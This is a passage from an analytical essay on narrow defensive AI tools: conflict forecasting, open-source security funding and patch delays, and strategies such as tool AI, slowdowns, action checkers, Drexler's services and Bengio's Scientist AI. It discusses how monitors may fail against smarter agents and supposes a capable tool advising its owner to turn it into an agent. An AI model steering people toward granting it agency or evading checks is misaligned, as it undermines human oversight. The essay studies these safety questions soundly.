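The clearest documented cases involve armed conflict. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, a model that predicts political violence up to six months ahead. CAST correctly predicted that one Brazilian state would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted a similar model, VIEWS. Both models learn from records of past conflict and related data, so they are much closer to strictly narrow systems than the Metaculus bots.

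Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, says his team finds conflict-forecasting models useful only where fighting is already under way. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict. A model for predicting AI disasters would be even less reliable, because it would have very few past disasters to learn from.

Officials also use general models for analysis. Kommersant's *ЦРУ использует ИИ для анализа данных и поиска шпионов*, citing Politico, reports that the CIA recently produced an intelligence report with AI for the first time. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has promised that AI will not "do the thinking" for its analysts, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. Digital Watch's *UK government applies AI to improve efficiency in transport policy consultations* describes how Britain's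 transport department uses AI to find common themes in consultation responses. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic has worked for the British government but doesn't describe the work.

None of these cases shows an AI forecast changing a decision about AI, but such cases may exist out of public view. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and Thomas's *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026) reports that even the ministry has no central record of AI use in these documents.

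Forecasts are now neglected less because of their price than because the most important questions resolve too late. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But a minister who must decide on licences this year can't wait until 2040 to learn which forecaster to trust. Conditional forecasts address the choice more directly, but the minister has no good way to tell whether a difference between two of them comes from the policy or from the circumstances in which a government would adopt it.

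Officials also have to defend their decisions in public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability carries no authority without an explanation, especially if a policy burdens people who doubt the danger. AI forecasters can write out their reasoning, which helps, but a clear argument for a 2% chance may still be wrong. Some suppliers may also oversell their products. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covers an investigation by the watchdog Project on Government Oversight into one company's claims about predicting global events. Before signing a contract, buyers could have a supplier forecast a few hundred short-term questions, though this would not test its forecasts of rare disasters.

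In interviews with Nesta, a British innovation charity, many policymakers also asked for more basic tools that could search their own archives and show what earlier governments had tried and why it worked or failed. A general model confined to those archives could do much of this, but Nesta found that the records are often scattered and that much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads.

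## Who pays for narrow defensive tools, and why is adoption slow?

Some defensive tools are already cheap to run. A forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars, and Fort scanned the whole FreeBSD core for under $100. Acting on the results costs much more, and the people who would benefit often have little reason to pay.

### Worth $5 million to everyone and too little to anyone

Suppose hardening a software library costs $1 million. The library has 10,000 users, and each would save $500 from fewer break-ins. The work is worth $5 million to them together, but no single user will pay $1 million to save $500. They could split the cost and pay $100 each. But the improved library is what economists call a public good. Anyone can download it for free, so each user would do even better by paying nothing while the others paid.

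The data-transfer program curl is an extreme case. Stenberg (2026), its founder and lead developer, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. But the project depends on a limited number of companies that buy support contracts, which let some of the developers work on it full time. A hundredth of a cent per installation each year would come to $3 million.

In July 2026, the curl team took a month off from vulnerability reports but promised to keep supporting paying customers. This gave companies that rely on curl a good reason to buy a contract, but *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that no new customers signed up. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected someone else to deal with any serious bug, and large companies may have needed more than a month to approve a contract.

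Demand is even weaker for protection against rare disasters. Suppose a water company has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Preventing the attack is worth $1 million a year to society. But if the company has only $100 million to lose, its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it will turn down a tool that costs $300,000 a year. The manager who turns it down will probably look sensible, because there is a 99% chance that no such attack will happen in the next ten years.

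Software projects can raise money more easily after a disaster. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says he is jealous of projects whose bugs "made the world burn for a while", because some of them then got the money to hire several full-time engineers. Curl has avoided such a disaster through decades of careful work, which makes it harder to raise money to continue that work.

Defensive tools also compete with general models for chips and staff. Suppose a company can earn $3 an hour by using a chip to answer customers' questions. Running a defensive tool on the same chip would prevent $15 of damage an hour, but the tool's users will pay only $1, so the company will use the chip to answer questions. The developer of a general model can also recover its development costs from people who want help with code, letters or research, while a model of viral escape has very few possible buyers.

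### Who has paid so far

Governments, charities and AI companies have filled part of the gap. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme still has a total budget of £59 million. Britain also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which had £27 million available in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The government promised a second round, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

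The AI for Math Fund is a charitable backer of mathematical tools. Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets added $13.5 million to the fund, bringing it to $31.5 million (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2025). Their announcement gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake, since Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* dates the new round to March 2026.

AI companies pay for some open-source security work. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Willison (2026) reports a separate two-year, $1.5 million grant from Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation, the organisation behind the Python programming language.

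Project Glasswing's announced commitments are much larger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announces up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, plus $4 million in donations. Its launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million of the $4 million went to two of the foundation's security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

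In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it announced another $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

DARPA awarded $29.5 million in prizes during its AI Cyber Challenge. Biodefence has received far more public money, although little of it went to AI. The US Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004 and provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments against biological and other weapons. Among private funders, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million in 2022 to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

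| Programme | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | From 2024 | Formal verification | ARIA |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5m in prizes | 2023–2025 | Systems that find and repair bugs | DARPA |
| Alignment Project | £27m | February 2026 | Alignment research | UK government |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5m | Total by March 2026 | AI tools for mathematics | Renaissance Philanthropy |
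| Open-source security grants | $12.5m | March 2026 | Help for maintainers | Linux Foundation |
| Python Software Foundation grant | $1.5m | January 2026, over two years | Python's security and general upkeep | Willison |
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100m in credits, $4m in donations | April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview, and open-source security | Anthropic |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35m in credits | August 2026 | Open-source security | Anthropic |
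| Project BioShield | $5.6bn | 2004, over ten years | Vaccines and treatments | US Congress |
| Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledges | $300m | January 2022 | Epidemic vaccines | CEPI |

Excluding the two biodefence rows, the funding in the table totals about $190 million in cash and $135 million in credits. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round was for $40 billion, more than 100 times that cash and credit combined.

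The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and the table leaves out what companies spend on their own security and safety research. Some of the money in the table doesn't pay for narrow systems, since Glasswing gives defenders access to a general model. Spending on general AI also produces the models that many defensive tools rely on. Equal spending would make no sense anyway, because a narrow tool such as a proof kernel doesn't need a data centre.

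The £20 million that ARIA first offered for its cybersecurity call is small compared with the potential benefits. ARIA starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020. Counting only purely technical attacks, it concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the defence would stop nearly all such attacks, but even a hundredth of it would be £10 billion a year, 500 times ARIA's initial offer.

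Credits are also worth less than their face value to some defenders. A maintainer can't use them to pay a colleague's salary, and they cost Anthropic only what it spends running its own model. Glasswing initially offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash, which suits an organisation that lacks computing power, but open-source maintainers more often lack time.

### From a bug report to an installed patch

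Curl used to pay people for reporting security bugs. During 2025, junk reports flooded in, many of them written by AI, and the project ended the payments on 1 February 2026. The junk then stopped, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a rise in both the number and the quality of reports from March. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

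Good reports take longer to handle than junk. Someone has to verify the claim, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, and explain it in a public advisory. If this takes six hours, one report a day is a full-time job. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and wanted more companies to fund curl so that it could hire developers.

Free AI help was also slow to arrive. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl team agreed with only one.

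Anthropic (2026) publishes figures on the same bottleneck across many projects. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12% of those reported.

False reports can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of them may be wrong. Even if all 3,225 were wrong and every patch fixed one of the other 1,862, maintainers would have patched only a third of the 1,862. Some reports were recent, though, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

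In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. The true delay is probably much longer, because that average leaves out bugs that had not yet been patched. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious bugs, and some had asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the bugs had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched bugs secret, since attackers could use them. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the record, but they can't independently judge the unpublished findings.

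Companies repair their own software faster than open-source projects repair theirs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses. It attributes the speed largely to customers' control over their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Companies also get much of the benefit of their own repairs, so the public-goods problem is smaller.

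A patch then has to reach the machines that need it. The ARPA-H official quoted earlier estimates that patching a vulnerability in healthcare takes an average of 491 days. If writing the patch takes two weeks of that time, a tool that writes patches instantly would shorten the delay by only about 3%.

A large American power company ran into a different obstacle when it found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and asked Stenberg to upgrade it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which application it was. This is one case, and nobody recorded how long the repair took, but it shows that people at risk can't always use a fix that already exists.

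Weak liability gives software suppliers less reason to adopt defensive tools quickly. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, and commercial contracts often limit it. For products sold from December 2026, a new European Union directive will make suppliers liable when defective software injures people or damages their property. It exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can still be liable. The directive does not cover a hospital's own financial losses.

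DNA suppliers face a similar incentive problem. A supplier that screens orders pays for the screening and may lose customers, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have caught a disease made with that DNA. Microsoft researchers noticed a gap in screening software in 2023, and new American rules won't take full effect until October 2027.

### Building tools before the market does

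Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought think that markets will eventually produce most of the valuable AI tools, but that deliberate effort could bring some of the neglected ones forward by many months or even years. They first propose building datasets, along with good benchmarks that give developers a target. For example, someone who wants an AI that helps people avoid bad decisions could collect examples of past mistakes. Researchers could save their working notes as well as their finished papers, since a model may learn more about research from the notes.

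Their second proposal is to reserve computing power. As AI does more of the research, which tools improve will increasingly depend on which projects get chips. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want AI companies and governments to commit computing power early to the important defensive applications. This would directly address the case of the chip that earns more from customers, but a company under pressure from rivals might break its commitment.

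They also want to prepare the people who will use the tools. This could mean building a better interface, establishing a trusted brand, or helping an institution prepare to adopt a tool quickly. A hospital, for example, might need spare equipment to test patches on. The curl and hospital cases suggest that such preparation could do more for cyber defence than another bug-finding tool.

Effort spent on narrow tools could be wasted if general models can soon do the same job. ARIA (2025) had this concern when it cancelled its plan for specialised AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests choosing work that markets neglect or that will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. A good dataset may also remain useful after a scaffold built for one model has become obsolete.

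A more serious worry is that better tools could speed up AI development in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that many tools, such as those for negotiation, are too far from core AI research to speed it up much. Such tools might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models.

For tools that do speed up AI, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time to prepare. Suppose each month of earlier access to a tool lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, while each month by which general AI arrives sooner raises it by 0.5. Getting a tool six months earlier would then lower the risk by 1.2 points. If building it brings general AI forward by one month, the risk still falls by 0.7 points overall, but if it brings general AI forward by three months, the risk rises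 by 0.3 points.

Nobody knows how much narrow defensive tools speed up general AI, but it clearly depends on the tool. DNA screening software is very unlikely to do so. Proof tools are harder to judge, because Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the ones ARIA funded to train their models.

### Prizes, advance purchases and mandates

Prizes work best when organisers can score the result. DARPA's contest produced seven working systems, and the finalists continued to find bugs in real software afterwards. But a one-off prize doesn't get a tool into a hospital or pay for its maintenance. To address part of this problem, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to teams that applied their systems to software used in critical infrastructure.

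An advance purchase is a promise to buy a product that meets a given standard. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and by 2020 more than 150 million children had received them. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder considered this encouraging, but without a control group they couldn't say how much of it was due to the commitment. The vaccines were already well into development by 2009, so this is better evidence that advance purchases increase supply than that they lead to new inventions.

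Under BioShield, the US government agreed in 2004 to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877 million for an anthrax vaccine, then cancelled the contract two years later when the company missed a deadline. Because payment was due on delivery, taxpayers avoided most of the cost, but VaxGen had to finance development itself. A government that wants verified software for hospitals might therefore do better to pay for development in stages and also promise to buy the finished product.

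Mandates are the most direct solution to the free-rider problem. If all 10,000 users of the library have to pay $100, the work gets done and each user comes out $400 ahead. But the people bound by a mandate must be able to comply. Before curl's month off, Stenberg learned that the rules for organisations that assign official numbers to vulnerabilities required a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. He replied that his team could ignore them, and no such report came in, so the rule wasn't tested.

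The American DNA rules have more force because suppliers that ignore them lose federally funded customers. It is too early to know how well they will work. A similar rule could require companies that sell products containing open-source software to fix known flaws by a deadline, which would give them a reason to pay maintainers for the repairs. Hospitals, however, would need exceptions for patches that might stop their equipment from working.

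## Could a safety strategy rest on narrow tools without general agents?

With enough money and the right rules, defenders could have many more narrow tools than they have now. Whether they could do without general agents depends partly on what others build, since an attacker with a general agent can look for gaps between the tools. People have proposed three strategies: permanently use narrow tools instead of general agents, use them to gain time until general AI is safe, or use them to check general systems.

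### Keeping three properties apart

In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. The Go program AlphaGo was extremely capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but not very capable. Aguirre would let developers build systems with two of the properties if they took great care. Keep the Future Human would forbid systems with all three until somebody can guarantee that they are secure. The guarantee would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

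He thinks people could still get almost everything they want from AI by combining several limited components. For example, one model could read medical papers, another could predict protein shapes, and ordinary software could pass the results to a doctor. The combination is general and capable, but people can see what passes between the parts.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without general AI, but argues that humanity can always build it later and may not survive building it too early. This argument is strong for a delay of a few years but gets weaker as the delay grows, because people who die in the meantime never receive the benefits.

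The physicist Max Tegmark calls the permitted systems "tool AI". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports his comparison with biotechnology, where legal standards forbid human cloning but companies still develop new medicines. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, proposes safety standards that depend on how many of Aguirre's three properties a system has to a high degree. A narrow system can have at most two, so it would avoid the strictest tier without a special exemption.

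Simply counting the properties misses some dangers, though. A model that designs viral genomes may have only one of the properties, yet its misuse could kill millions. Autonomy is also hard to regulate, because an engineer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by adding a scaffold.

Computing power is easier to measure, and Aguirre would cap it. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about

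6 × parameters × tokens

calculations. A biological model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data would need about 4 × 10²². A general model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶, almost 3,000 times as many. A cap between the two would exempt the biological model without requiring anyone to define "narrow". But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the smaller budget would be enough to match the general model in a little over seven years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would eventually start to catch narrow models as well.

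### Buying time, and the 2026 calls to slow down

A less ambitious strategy is to delay more powerful general AI while narrow tools make society harder to attack and researchers work on alignment. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the option to slow down because competition keeps any company or country from doing so alone. They don't specify that narrow tools should be used during the slowdown.

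Amodei then called for a slowdown in September. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him but policymakers' reactions varied. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced a delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic won't begin pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January.

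The company had planned to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

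Amodei also wants Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments before each training run, outside tests, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The fuller Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes two further principles. One would limit how fast AI can improve AI by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself. The other would directly slow development of the most powerful models, preferably by forbidding companies to train or deploy a model above a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

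These rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most makers of narrow tools could presumably continue their work. But Amodei would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours and proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it can protect against the next level's risks, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. Perplexity also seems a poor measure of danger, because a new scaffold can make a model much more autonomous without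 changing its perplexity.

No law yet requires any of this. UA.News reports that OpenAI hasn't explained what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to. Competitors that agree to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they would.

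A leading company could delay only briefly before its rivals caught up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the essay, reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month lead would cover about four delays of six weeks, while a three-month lead over an American rival would cover two. Six weeks is enough for a company to improve its own security, but much less than hospitals need to install a patch or DNA suppliers need to adopt better screening. Getting defences like these in place would require a delay of years, which hardly any company could sustain alone.

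### Checkers around general systems

Developers could also keep building general systems but let them act only through a narrower system that checks their actions, like the firewall in front of the water company's pump. This needs far less cooperation, because a company can install a checker whatever its rivals do.

A checker can be much simpler than the system it checks if it receives evidence it can verify step by step, as a proof kernel does. A monitor that has to decide whether an unfamiliar plan is harmful has no such evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that an AI guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, narrow checkers will be enough only where people can state the rules precisely. For everything else, the checker has to be a very capable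 general system, so it matters whether such a system has to be an agent.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler thought that AI could be general without general agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another estimate the costs, and another look for weaknesses, while engineers choose among the results. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

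Drexler's best example is translation. A superb translation system would need knowledge of psychology, geophysics and many other subjects, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and its task would end there. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without broad goals. Drexler also separated development from use. A company can use enormous resources to build a translation system, test the finished product thoroughly, and release a version that can't modify itself.

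Drexler expected such services to arrive before general agents and to leave little reason to build them. The second prediction looks wrong so far, since AI companies build general agents and use them in their own research. His account of how AI research would be automated has held up better. He expected AI to speed up the search for better methods while people still decided what it searched for, much as Anthropic's researchers chose the flaws and benchmarks for their agents.

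Drexler didn't claim that services would be safe by default. They could help bad actors or make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he thought researchers needed to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. His model is a good argument that people can get general abilities without general agents, but someone could still build the agents.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

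Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would know about the whole world but only make predictions. In his view, society can benefit from AI without agents (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero's most detailed case for the design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026).

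The design starts with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may pick up human goals along the way. Suppose someone posts online that a vaccine is useless. LawZero would record only that this person made the claim on that date. "The vaccine is useless" would be a separate statement whose probability the system has to work out from all its evidence. For a statement y in a context x, the system's answer Q should approximate

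P(y | x, D),

the probability of y given x and the data D.

Training never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its answers, because such rewards might teach it to make predictions that make themselves come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, so forecasts of 5% and 90% might each turn out to be accurate if published. LawZero leaves the choice between such forecasts to ordinary software with written rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the forecast that is less likely to lead to harm.

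That software also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The same predictor could check the actions of another company's agent. Small increases in risk can compound, though. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.01%, and the guardrail allows any answer that multiplies the odds by up to 1.1. If 50 answers each come close to this limit, the chance rises to about 1.2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest setting a risk budget for the whole series of answers.

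Their main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. They sort the possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

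If R is one in a billion and C is 100, the chance is at most one in ten million. The usefulness of this bound depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either of them in practice.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the chance could be far higher. If one in a million predictors had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the chance would be at least one in a million.

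The paper offers a promising specification rather than a working system. It states what the data labelling must achieve but gives no complete method for achieving it. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now working on extensions that act as agents, so even LawZero doesn't plan to stop at prediction.

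LawZero started with $30 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's March 2025 funding round. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test parts of Scientist AI at scale. But Bengio wants governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of Mythos had made him expect serious trouble sooner. LawZero has therefore turned to goals it can reach earlier, such as showing that a different way of training avoids teaching AI to cheat. Bengio also called for an urgent stop to developing ever more capable systems, particularly to using computing power to train them. He evidently doesn't expect Scientist AI to be enough without a slowdown.

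### Will people turn tools into agents?

The best-known objection to relying on tools, from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is partly economic. If a person who approves each trade accounts for half of a trading system's delay, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, so a competitor that removes the person will win. As AI improves, the person also catches fewer mistakes and may introduce some.

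Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives its data. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do.

Experience since then mostly supports Gwern's view. Anthropic's automated researchers did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and bug-finding systems work better when they can run the program. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if nobody set out to build one.

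But Gwern's argument shows only that autonomy is useful, not that generality is. AlphaProof chooses thousands of steps on its own as it searches for a proof, yet it can't do anything outside Lean. Narrow agents like this can provide many of the benefits Gwern describes. The economic argument is also weaker for tasks that don't reward speed. A DNA supplier loses little by letting a person review a suspicious order, and if the law requires the review, its competitors can't gain an advantage by skipping it. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. The pressure to use agents is strongest where people must keep up with a rival or an attacker, as in trading, war and the defence of a live network.

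*Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler problem. If asked for the best plan to achieve a goal, a very capable tool may suggest turning itself into an agent, since it is the most powerful resource its owner has. Unlike a protein model, a general adviser could propose this, and a person under pressure might agree.

### Does safety work need the newest models?

AI companies give another reason not to rely on narrow tools. In its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. Pachocki similarly argues for using more powerful AI to understand how models generalise. Amodei's exemption for safety work fits this view because it would let companies use their newest models for safety work while delaying their use for capabilities work.

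Researchers who want to understand advanced models need access to some, but that doesn't mean anyone has to keep making more advanced ones. Many of the problems arise only if someone does. The exemption for safety research could also become a loophole, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety but also makes it a better agent.

A related objection is that general models make the best narrow tools, which is partly why ARIA gave up on specialised AI. This is a serious problem for a plan that avoids general models entirely, but less so for one that stops at existing models, since defenders could keep using those for narrow tasks. Small and older models have found serious bugs, and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired much of the misalignment in a slightly more capable model. But a freeze would also leave attackers with the models they already have. In early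 2025, Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. The agents of 2026 are much more powerful than that, so his strategy may now require governments to restrict systems that companies already use.

### One developer who refuses

All three strategies have to deal with developers who won't take part, but they differ in how much this matters.

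| Strategy | Does everyone have to agree? | How much time must it buy? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools instead of general agents | Nearly everyone able to build a dangerous agent | Unlimited, or until someone can guarantee safety | Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, but a scaffold added later is not |
| Tools to buy time | The leaders, and soon anyone who could overtake them | Probably years, if defences are to catch up | Similar for training, but checking how a company uses a new model takes inspectors inside it |
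| Checkers around general systems | No | None, if the checkers are good enough | Anyone can recheck a published proof, but not easily whether a monitor judges harm well |

Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous general agent, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of breaking an agreement not to. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 18% within two years and 87% within twenty. A lasting ban therefore needs a way to catch and stop a developer before it finishes, while a short delay might work on good faith alone. The number of developers able to break the agreement would also grow as chips and training methods improve, unless governments controlled both.

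Tegmark's answer to the worry about China, quoted in the Future of Life Institute newsletter, is that China won't want general AI either, because nobody would be able to control it. If every government believed this, each would have a selfish reason not to build it, much as no government wants to release a plague that would kill its own people. But a government that thinks it can control the technology, or that its rival is about to try, has a reason to go ahead. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help governments reach an agreement more than better narrow tools would.

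Tools that check AI systems don't require agreement, but they can't protect against systems that reckless developers leave unchecked. This is why ARIA's gatekeeper no longer has a central role.
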